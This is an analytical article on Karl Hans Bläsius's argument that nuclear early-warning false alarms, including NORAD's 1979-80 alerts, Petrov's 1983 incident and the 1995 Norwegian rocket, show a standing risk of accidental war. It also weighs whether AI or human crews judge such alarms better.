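# Karl Hans Bläsius on nuclear false alarms as evidence of the risk of accidental war

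## Bläsius's argument and the warning systems it is about

Karl Hans Bläsius is a German computer scientist who has worked since 1983 on what he calls "Atomkrieg aus Versehen", nuclear war by mistake. He means a nuclear war that starts from an error or misjudgement rather than a decision to attack. The error he mostly has in mind is a false alarm, a report of a nuclear attack when there is none. Nuclear powers run early-warning systems of satellites, radars, computers and crews to detect missiles before they land, and these systems have produced several false alarms. Bläsius treats those as evidence that the next one could end in war. The strength of that evidence depends on the details of each case and on how a warning becomes a decision to launch.

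### Career and writings

Bläsius came to the subject from artificial intelligence. He began researching AI in 1981, first in Karlsruhe and then in Kaiserslautern, according to Marischka's (2026) review of his latest book, *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null*. He took his doctorate in Kaiserslautern in 1986 under Jörg Siekmann, the first professor of computer science and artificial intelligence in Germany. He then worked for AEG and IBM and at the university of applied sciences in Dortmund, according to the profile *Prof. Dr. Karl Hans Bläsius* by bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation. He was professor of computer science at Trier from 1990 to 2017.

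His research at Trier was on document analysis, such as software that reads and sorts scanned invoices, and it has influenced how he thinks about missiles. A sorting program with a low threshold finds nearly everything it is looking for but also produces many false finds. Raising the threshold reduces the false finds but makes the program miss more real ones. Marischka singles out the book's pages on this trade-off as especially relevant to military uses. Warning systems face it too, since the more their designers try to avoid missing a launch, the more often the system will report one that never took place.

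In the early 1980s many German computer scientists were worried about automatic warning systems in Europe. The prospect of such systems was a main reason for the founding in 1984 of FIfF, an association of computer professionals concerned with peace, according to the editors of its journal (FIfF-Kommunikation, 2021). Bläsius's first paper on the subject was *Computergestützte Frühwarn- und Entscheidungssysteme* (Bläsius and Siekmann, 1987), on computerised warning and decision systems, in the journal *Informatik-Spektrum*. After a long interval he began to publish on it often. He helped to set up the initiative "Atomkrieg aus Versehen" and its website. With Reiner Schwalb, a retired brigadier general and former defence attaché in Moscow, and Michael Staack, a professor of international relations, he edited *Künstliche Intelligenz und nukleare Bedrohungen* (2022), a volume on AI and nuclear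 threats. His book *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* ("Artificial Intelligence and War") came out in February 2026. Marischka finds that it sometimes reads as if it were stuck in the 1980s, but means this partly as praise, because people then knew that things could go wrong at any moment and have since preferred to forget it.

### Second strike and launch on warning

In *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen*, Bläsius and Siekmann (2021) credit nuclear deterrence with having kept every potential attacker from starting a nuclear war so far. The deterrent is second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Their slogan for it is "whoever shoots first dies second". States protect this capability by spreading their weapons over many places and carriers, such as silos, submarines and aircraft, so that no single attack can disarm them.

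A state that is sure of its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, can wait to see whether a warning is real, so a false alarm does not lead it to fire. Launch on warning removes this safeguard. A state using it fires after a warning but before the reported attack lands, to save missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy. Bläsius and Siekmann therefore describe it as a provision for when the second-strike capability is itself in danger.

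The great nuclear powers have second-strike capabilities, so their leaders could wait when an alarm comes and still retaliate if the attack proved real. In *The Risk of Accidental Nuclear War and the War in Ukraine*, dated four days after the Russian invasion, Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb (2022) acknowledge that waiting would accord with accepted principles, but list reasons why a head of state might not. Striking back is easier and more effective before the country has been hit. A leader who already expects an attack will more readily believe the alarm. The country may be in such distress that its leader is thinking of using nuclear weapons anyway. A leader may also want to order the retaliation in person rather than leave it to whoever survives.

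These reasons make a launch on warning conceivable, and Staack and colleagues claim only that it "cannot be excluded". This establishes a risk but not its size. The second and third reasons apply mainly in a crisis, so the danger they describe varies greatly over time.

### How a warning travels

A warning starts with a signal from a sensor. American satellites detect the infrared radiation from a rocket's exhaust, so they can report a launch soon after it happens. Radars detect an intercontinental missile only later, once its warhead has risen above the horizon, but they can also pick up missiles fired from submarines near the coast, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains. Listening devices at sea track submarines and ships, according to bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*. Computers then work out what kind of object the sensors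 have detected, how fast and how high it is flying, and where it is heading. Bläsius and Siekmann accept that people could not do this part without machines.

The results go to a command post. The American one, as Borning (1987) described it, lay under 1,200 feet of granite in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, and belonged to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack on North America. The Soviet Union reportedly had a similar underground centre about 50 kilometres from Moscow. If an American warning looks serious enough, officers convene a Threat Assessment Conference, which includes the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The next stage involves the president, according to Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* The Soviet duty officer had to report to his superiors, who could pass the warning up to the head of state.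 An alarm therefore has to go through several people before anyone can launch in response to it.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. In that time, the state must detect the missile, hold conferences, decide, order a launch and get its own missiles out of their silos. Bläsius and Siekmann estimate that this leaves a few minutes to judge the alarm. They expect new weapons, including hypersonic missiles, to shorten that time further.

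### The argument

Bläsius has made much the same case in several articles since 2021. Put as a list of premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Early-warning systems produce false alarms and will go on doing so.
2. Human judgement and luck stopped the past alarms from leading to war.
3. Neither people nor machines can judge an alarm reliably in the time available.
4. Therefore accidental nuclear war is a standing risk as long as states may launch on warning.

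Bläsius and Siekmann argue that false alarms will continue because their causes are so varied. Past causes include hardware, software and operator errors, unusual effects of sunlight and moonlight, and flocks of birds on radar. They expect the sources of error to multiply as there are more drones in the air, more satellites and debris in space, and more states building their own warning systems. They also write that false alarms happen regularly but normally stay secret. This may well be true, but they give no figure or source, and readers cannot check a claim about secret events.

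Bläsius and Siekmann give two recent examples of alarms that became public because they were sent to many people by mistake. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent a missile warning to mobile phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. In December 2020 the control centre at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, told people on the base to take cover from an incoming missile. The missile was real but was part of a Russian exercise, and the base soon gave the all-clear. Both cases confirm that crews and officials can misread the information they receive. They are weaker evidence about nuclear launch, because the warnings were instructions to take shelter and no head of state had to make a decision.

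Bläsius repeatedly writes that past alarms came to nothing "only by great luck". His standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite report of five American missiles to be false. But if the crews had good reasons to disbelieve their instruments, the outcome depended more on judgement and less on luck than the phrase suggests.

Bläsius thinks no one can judge an alarm reliably because the data are uncertain, vague and incomplete, and his training shows most in this part of his argument. He and Siekmann explain these terms with everyday examples. A child's child is always a grandchild, but a car's owner is only usually the person using it, so a conclusion drawn from the second rule is uncertain. "A heavy car needs a lot of fuel" is vague because "heavy" and "a lot" are matters of degree, so a program has to give the statement a value between 0 (false)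 and 1 (true). When information is missing, the program assumes what is typical, for example that a bird can fly, which is wrong if the bird is an ostrich. AI researchers have methods for handling all three problems, but the conclusions can still be wrong, and a program can detect a mistake only if it runs into a contradiction.

The brightness of a flash and the size of a radar echo are vague in this way, and some signals may never arrive. Bläsius therefore argues in *AUSDRUCK* (2024), the magazine of Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an antimilitarist association in Tübingen, that the problem will remain however good AI becomes. This is a sensible way to put the argument, since it does not depend on the flaws of any particular generation of software. But it shows only that a warning system cannot be certain. Such a system could still be wrong very rarely, and how rarely is an engineering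 question that the three adjectives cannot settle.

His doubts about people have more to do with time. A machine's assessment may rest on hundreds of weighted features, and checking it could take hours or days. An officer who has minutes can only accept or reject it unchecked. Bläsius adds that officers will come to trust a machine that has usually been right, and that anyone who wrongly overrules it can expect to be held responsible. He suspects that the common demand for a "man in the loop", a person who makes the final decision, may produce only the appearance of control.

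An officer does have context knowledge, which is what he knows beyond the sensor data, such as the political situation and what a real attack would look like. This knowledge protects against error in quiet times, when nobody expects an attack, but in a crisis it makes a false alarm more believable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain signal is ten thousand times as likely to appear during an attack as on an ordinary night. If the officer thought beforehand that the odds of an attack were one to a million, the signal raises them to only one to a hundred, and he should assume a fault. If a crisis had already put the odds at one to a thousand, the same signal raises them to ten to one in favor of an attack. His reasoning is correct in both cases, so a false alarm in a crisis could persuade even a careful officer.

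Bläsius takes his illustration from outside the nuclear field. In January 2020, days after the United States had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner with 176 people on board. The crew was expecting an American attack and mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile, although its radar echo was too large for one. Bläsius and Siekmann think that a machine might have done better here and worse in Petrov's place. In their English article *Unintended nuclear war* (February 2021), they write that an AI system in Petrov's place would have been more likely to take the attack for real. In their longer German article, published later that year, they write only that it "possibly" would have. Nobody has run either comparison, so the more cautious wording is justified.

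The best reply to this part of the argument is that crews do not have to rely on a single instrument. During the NORAD alarm of 1979, PBS recounts, officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars within minutes, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) calls such reassurance the most important function the American warning satellites have had. Bläsius and Siekmann answer that an independent check may not always be available, because new steerable missiles can evade detection and an enemy can interfere with sensors. If so, an empty radar screen no longer proves that nothing is coming. This answer has some force for future weapons but much less for the ballistic missiles of the Cold War, whose exhaust the satellites could detect from almost anywhere. It therefore does little to show that nobody could judge the alarms of that period.

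Bläsius and Siekmann direct their conclusion at launch on warning and only incidentally at AI. They call it fundamentally unacceptable to use warning systems for a counterattack before the enemy's missiles land, whether people, machines or both make the decision. Most of their argument does not depend on what they say about AI.

### Which incidents he cites

For an argument that leans so heavily on the past, Bläsius's articles name rather few incidents.

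| Text | Nuclear or missile false alarms | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bläsius and Siekmann, *Unintended nuclear war* (2021) | October 1960; September 1983 (Petrov) | Airliner over Iran, 2020 |
| Bläsius and Siekmann, *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (2021) | September 1983; Hawaii 2018; Ramstein 2020; Cuban missile crisis and early 1980s in general terms | Airliner over Iran, 2020 |
| Staack and colleagues (2022) | None by name | None |
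| Bläsius in *AUSDRUCK* (2024) | September 1983 | Cuban missile crisis, in general terms; NATO's exercise Able Archer, November 1983, as a "what if"; airliner over Iran, 2020 |
| *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* (2026), as Marischka describes it | Several from the Cold War, which the review does not name | None in the review |

None of the four articles mentions the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980, which are documented in declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, or the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, the rocket set off an alarm in Russia that apparently went all the way up the chain of command. The omission of the NORAD alarms is more surprising, because Bläsius and Siekmann write that many past alarms reported a mass attack with nuclear missiles, yet the one Cold War alarm their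 German article describes, Petrov's, involved only five. In the NORAD alarm of 3 June 1980, by contrast, the main American warning centres all received notice of a large incoming strike, according to the Future of Life Institute.

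## First premise: warning systems produce false alarms

The NORAD alarms that Bläsius leaves out of his articles are the best evidence for his first premise. American officials had to explain these alarms to the president and Congress. Much of what they wrote is now public and shows in detail how a warning system came to report attacks that nobody had launched.

### October 1960

The only early American alarm that Bläsius cites, that of 5 October 1960, is much less well documented. A warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive, which refers to a formerly top-secret 1975 history, adds only that the mistake quickly became clear. It mentions no movement of forces.

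The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that week for the United Nations General Assembly. As the story is usually told, officers at NORAD doubted the alarm because Moscow was unlikely to bomb a country while its own leader was there. If so, they used context knowledge that they were lucky to have, since Khrushchev was usually at home. But the Archive's short account does not mention him, and his visit may have mattered less than the story suggests.

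### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles displayed at 1,400. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright 2015) describes the pattern as that of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos, and nothing on the screens showed that it was an error.

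The picture was so convincing because it came from a simulation. According to the National Security Archive, staff were testing software on NORAD's computers when the simulated attack passed into the live warning display, and nobody could later reproduce the fault. Newspapers mistakenly reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. Four months later, NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

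Officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference, the stage before the one that includes the president. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what ended the alarm in a memo to President Carter. The memo is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brown wrote that within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed evidence that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The conference dismissed the attack as spurious in less than six minutes.

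Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles "went on full alert". Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's version is more likely because, although he had reason to defend his department, he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the event, to a president who could check.

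Brown also assured Carter that this could not happen again, because nobody would connect the test computer to the main system again without warning everyone concerned. The next alarms came half a year later and had a different cause.

### June 1980

NORAD sent a continuous stream of messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a device that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they traced the fault to a single integrated circuit, which cost 46 cents.

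The first sign came on 28 May, when for six seconds a screen at SAC showed 2,020 missiles and one at the Pentagon's alternate command centre showed 9,000. Nobody acted on these numbers, but NORAD began to look for the cause.

The serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June. Its course can be pieced together from the senators' report, from Brown's memo to Carter four days later, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and from a NORAD chronology by Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*:

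| Minutes after the first display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines; the screen soon clears and the crews shut the engines down but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles from submarines |
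| 14–15 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a first conference; NORAD judges the data false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32–33 | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

At one point the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 intercontinental missiles had already landed. NORAD's screen showed no missiles throughout the incident because its data travelled by another route.

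Oddly, the duty officer raised the alarm a level with the second conference after everyone involved had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way of closing the incident and making sure that all parties knew there was no threat. That may be so, but the procedure for a serious threat also put an aircraft in the air over the Pacific in response to data that NORAD had already rejected.

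The false alarm recurred on 6 June, after NORAD had put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June to try to reproduce the error. NORAD had also installed a program to catch the error, but the program did not catch it at once. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and its crews started their engines again. The Pentagon's conference ended within about four minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for another thirteen. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

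The chip was probably the cause, but this has not been proven. Replacing zeros with twos can produce 200, 220 and 2,020, but not the figure of 9,000 from 28 May or the 6 missiles shown on the Pentagon's screen on 6 June. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### Brzezinski's telephone call

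The best-known story about these alarms has no settled date. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, tells it in his memoirs as he heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems were reporting no launches.

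When the National Security Archive published its first set of documents in 2012, it dated the calls to 9 November 1979. Kimball, who revised his article in 2020 after the Archive had released more documents, dates them to 3 June 1980 but still gives the 1979 simulation as their cause. The hour and the numbers fit June better. The alarm of 3 June began before half past two in the morning, and screens showed 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles, closer to Brzezinski's figures than the 1,400 of November. Only the cause Gates gives, a misplaced exercise tape, fits 1979.

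Events on a third night may have influenced the memory. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Odom himself about a missile supposedly fired from a submarine off Oregon, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). He told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. In his own note to Carter the day after the June alarm, *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski does not mention being woken. Most likely, the calls came on 3 June and Brzezinski or Gates later attributed them to the wrong cause. Writers who use the story to show how close the November 1979 alarm came to the president are probably using the wrong alarm.

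### How often it happened

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that American officers held to judge signals. The lowest level, the missile display conference, involved only the duty officers at the command posts.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment | 2 | 2 |
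| Missile Attack (includes the president) | 0 | 0 |

Officers thus held nearly seven routine conferences a day and looked into a possible threat about twice a week. Most of these concerned real heat sources or sensor adjustments that nobody took for an attack, so they should not all be called false alarms. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, criticises earlier researchers for counting every possible threat as a false alarm, which made the danger look greater. Marsh counts six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 to 1980 and none in the later years she covers.

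The four Threat Assessment Conferences are a better measure. Two were held over the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. The one on 3 October 1979, the night of Odom's telephone call, was held because a radar mistook a spent rocket falling out of orbit for a missile. The fourth, in March 1980, followed the launch of real missiles in a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom 1980) reports that the projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Within eighteen months, four different causes had each produced an alarm serious enough to bring in senior commanders.

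The most important figure is only an estimate. NORAD told the senators that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980. This gives some support to Bläsius's claim that false alarms are more common than the public knows, though two or three a year is a modest number.

### Why engineers cannot remove the errors

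After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that "there should be no errors in such matters". Bläsius thinks errors are unavoidable, and gives two kinds of reasons.

Bläsius argues that sensor data are uncertain, vague and incomplete. The falling rocket of October 1979 is a good example. Its path was much like a missile's, and the radar data alone were not enough to identify it.

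Bläsius's 2026 book uses two measures from document analysis to describe the trade-off between missed launches and false reports. Recall is the share of real cases that a system finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites observe 10 missile launches and 100,000 harmless flashes. On a strict setting, the system reports 8 of the launches and 2 of the flashes, so recall and precision are both 80 percent. On a sensitive setting, it reports all 10 launches but also 990 flashes, so recall rises to 100 percent and precision falls to 1 percent.

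A warning system has to favour sensitivity over avoiding false alarms, because a missed attack could destroy the country. Hart and Goldwater call the balance "a continuing problem" and attribute the large number of conferences to the need for sensitivity. Marsh goes further and writes that reducing either missed attacks or false alarms always increases the other. That is true of a single sensor of fixed quality, but a better sensor, or a second one of a different kind, can reduce both.

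But the trade-off does not explain the two worst American alarms. In November 1979 and June 1980 the sensors detected nothing, so changing their sensitivity would have made no difference. The errors arose in a computer in 1979 and in a message device in 1980. Bläsius's other reason is stronger here. He argues that the software is too complex for anyone to remove every fault, and that engineers can test the whole system only in simulation because nobody can stage a nuclear attack to try it out. Both alarms also involved tests. A simulation produced the false attack in 1979, and the message device that failed in 1980 sent a constant stream of zeros to show that the lines were working.

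Changes to a warning system can still reduce the number of errors. After June 1980 NORAD removed the count of missiles from its test message and added a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, which it had previously had no way of knowing. It also got its separate test computer. Marsh's count of no further false alarms by 1985 suggests that such measures helped, although Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. Engineers can evidently remove a particular fault once it has appeared, but Bläsius's point is about faults that have not yet appeared.

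### The objection that the system worked

Those who find these alarms less frightening have a good case. Each time, officers compared the screens with the satellites and radars, found no missiles and stood the forces down. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980 and that, although the machines had failed, "the total system worked properly". Crews started the bombers' engines to save the planes from destruction on the ground, and many further orders would have had to follow before they attacked anyone. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy treats the senators' findings as refuting the claim that false warnings nearly led to war.

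This reply, however, concedes the first premise. The same senators wrote that there was no guarantee against further false alerts: "They will occur". Brown came to hold much the same view. In November 1979 he had found the system's performance reassuring. On 7 June 1980 he told Carter that the new incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious. A week later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) wrote that the automated parts might mislead from time to time but that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its source. In July he warned that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert". Brown and Bläsius therefore agree that the machines will fail again, but disagree about how far people can be trusted to catch the errors.

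Brown's trust depended on those people having something to check the screens against, and Bläsius doubts they always will. In June 1980, SAC's officers could already make only part of this check themselves. SAC directly received data from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, but data from the northern radars, which tracked intercontinental missiles, reached it only through NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, its officers therefore had to rely on NORAD for the northern radar data.

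The sensors were also easy to read that night because there were no real launches to detect. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the Archive summarises, points out that a false alert could have been more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test. The exercise near the Kuril Islands had taken place less than three months earlier. If the chip had failed during that exercise, the satellites would have detected real launches while the screens showed hundreds. The officers would probably still have noticed that four missiles from a familiar test area did not match the numbers on their screens, but they might have needed longer than the two or three minutes Brown reported to Carter.

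## Second premise: human judgement stopped the alarms

During the NORAD alarms, American officers could check their screens against other sensors within minutes. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had much less information in September 1983, and Bläsius's second premise relies on him more than on anyone else. Writers often cite Boris Yeltsin as well, because the Russian president is said to have stayed calm in January 1995 when a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American missile. How much either man's judgement contributed depends on what would have happened without it.

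### Petrov's night

Petrov was a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning the programs of Oko, the Soviet warning satellite system, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The Soviet Union had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Petrov regularly worked shifts at its control centre south of Moscow to keep up with the system, and on this night he was standing in for a sick colleague.

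Shortly after midnight on 26 September an alarm sounded, and the screen indicated a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Four more launch warnings followed. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov's job was to check such warnings and report to the warning system's headquarters. Headquarters reported to the General Staff, which would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

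Bläsius and Siekmann write that the satellite had passed its checks and that the rules therefore required Petrov to pass the warning on. Their English article adds that he decided against his orders, which makes him sound more disobedient than he was. He did report to his superiors, telling them that the alarm was false. The warning may also have gone to the General Staff without him. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) think so in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, because Petrov later recalled the staff calling him for more information.

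He gave several reasons over the years. He had been briefed that an American attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles, all from one base. He also knew that Oko had flaws. Twelve of its satellites had already failed, according to a study of the case by Chatham House, the London international affairs institute. The alert's high reliability grade made him suspicious too, because the system should not have been able to reach that grade under the conditions of that night. He told the journalist David Hoffman that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". Later in life he put the odds that the attack was real at fifty-fifty.

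Petrov also gave as a reason that the ground radars showed nothing, but when he made his decision they would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. The satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars at most 15, and Petrov made up his mind less than five minutes after the alarm began.

Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected by high clouds over Montana. Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. The Soviet designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the satellite, the missile field and the Sun could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. As one cloud after another did so, the computer counted another launch.

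The explanation is an informed guess, but it fits with a change the Soviet Union apparently made the following year, when it began using a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same fields from a second angle. It fits badly with Chatham House's account that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and their readings matched the first. A reflection that depends on such an exact alignment should not have caused false readings on several satellites at once.

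Petrov had sound reasons for his decision because he knew how the machine worked, so it does not look like blind luck, though it was lucky that he was on duty. Bruce Blair, who had met Petrov, believed that other officers might have been trained to accept a computer's assessment as final, but that Petrov had not. The aftermath did not encourage others to follow his example. His commander praised him, but investigators then pressed him about why he had not written everything down at the time, and he came to believe that they wanted a scapegoat. Bläsius expects officers who wrongly overrule a machine to be blamed, and Petrov received some blame even though he was right.

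### Would a launch have followed?

*The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, states that a retaliatory strike "would have been almost certain" in the climate of 1983. Chatham House writes that nuclear war could "very easily" have resulted. Bläsius and Siekmann credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear strike and counter-strike.

For that to be true, Petrov's superiors would have had to believe the alarm, and the leadership would then have had to fire before any American warhead landed. Both are doubtful. Three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If he had confirmed the attack, these officers would have waited perhaps ten minutes for the radars to pick up the warheads. The radars would have picked up nothing, with about a quarter of an hour still left before the supposed impact.

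The second step is more doubtful still. Chatham House itself reports that the Soviet posture was probably launch under attack, which means waiting until the first warheads explode and then firing the missiles that survive. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces and one of the three who analysed the satellite's orbit, described the Soviet and Russian system in the same way. He told Russia Matters for *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear detonations on Russian territory. If he is right, a false alarm that was believed would at worst have led to a preliminary command, which readies the chain of command to pass on a launch order. The launch order itself would have required detonations.

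This reply has limits. Outsiders know Soviet procedure only from memoirs, interviews and inference, and Podvig and his co-authors had earlier written that the arrangements for authorising a launch in 1983 were unclear. Leaders can also depart from procedure. Andropov had feared an American first strike for years, and in 1981, as head of the KGB, he had started an intelligence operation to look for signs of one. A preliminary command that autumn would itself have been dangerous. But nothing known supports "almost certain". Petrov most likely spared his superiors about fifteen minutes of serious alarm, though he may have done much more.

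### The Norwegian rocket

On 21 December 1994, before the alarm of 25 January 1995, the Norwegian foreign ministry sent a letter telling neighbouring countries, including Russia, that scientists would launch a research rocket to study the northern lights. The letter gave the launch site, the areas where parts would fall and a launch period of 15 January to 10 February, but no exact time, since that depended on the weather. It apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. In one account the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the General Staff, and in another it got lost in the post. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but it did not cover scientific rockets.

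The rocket was larger than those Norway had launched before. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, explains why the Russian system mistook it for a Trident, an American missile fired from submarines. The radar was too coarse to measure the size of the rocket's stages and recorded only their position and speed. It detected only the third and fourth stages, which moved much like the first and second stages of a Trident. The rocket also shed its nose cone at about the same height as a Trident would. A computer compared these data with its stored examples and reported a Trident. The rocket's path was also alarming because it suited a single warhead meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind the Russian radars before a larger attack.

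The radar operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A general on duty then decided to send the alert to the highest levels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. Accounts differ on what happened next.

According to the Nuclear Museum, Yeltsin told the press the next day that he had used his "little black case" for the first time. The case, called the Cheget, links the president to his commanders and lets him authorise a launch. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a US Missile* follows the popular version, in which Yeltsin consulted his advisers and concluded that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control advocate quoted by Russia Matters, goes further and says that Yeltsin resisted officers who told him he had to launch, though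 he introduces this claim with "We believe".

Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He expects that it stopped at the command centre of the early-warning army, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the scene with the briefcase the next day. There were motives for staging it. The newspaper *Kommersant* suggested that same week that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons while the war in Chechnya was making its army look weak. The missile-warning troops were trying to avoid a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces, so they had a strong reason to appear indispensable. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, accepts that the system activated the briefcase, but he writes that the alert was over in minutes and reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases.

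The disagreement about Yeltsin matters less than it seems, because most accounts agree that the rocket's path ended the alert. An officer told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and that the situation therefore called for nothing extraordinary. Wright estimates that it took about ten minutes to establish that it was not an attack. The rocket came down in the sea near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch. Yeltsin himself said that he and his commanders followed it "from beginning to end". People helped by doing nothing irreversible in the meantime. A program plotting the same track would have shown just as soon that the rocket was harmless, so the case is better evidence for the value of waiting than for Yeltsin's judgement.

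Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA officer, nevertheless called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, saw no danger in it, "none at all". Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". Pry's ranking holds only if the president had opened the briefcase in earnest and was about to decide how to respond, which is the least certain part of the story.

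### People and machines compared

In 1983 and in 1995 a computer assessed the signal first and got it wrong. These errors are the closest thing to evidence for what Bläsius and Siekmann say about a machine in Petrov's place, although those programs were far simpler than current ones. In their English article, an AI system both classifies the signal as an attack and starts the counterattack. But a program that mistakes a cloud for a missile can start a war only if somebody has also given it the power to launch.

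Petrov's main reason would have been easy to program into a machine. Chatham House notes that programmers could include the number of incoming missiles among a system's criteria, but sees the difficulty in anticipating every other situation. A rule that dismisses small attacks would have given the right answer in Petrov's case. But when the Russian military saw the Norwegian rocket in 1995, it feared a single warhead sent ahead to blind the radars, and the same rule would make a machine ignore such an attack.

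Bläsius and Siekmann cite the Ukrainian airliner shot down over Iran in January 2020 as a case where human judgement failed. Iran had just attacked American positions in Iraq, and they think the air-defence crew gave this context too much weight. A machine might have had time to look up the civilian flight plans.

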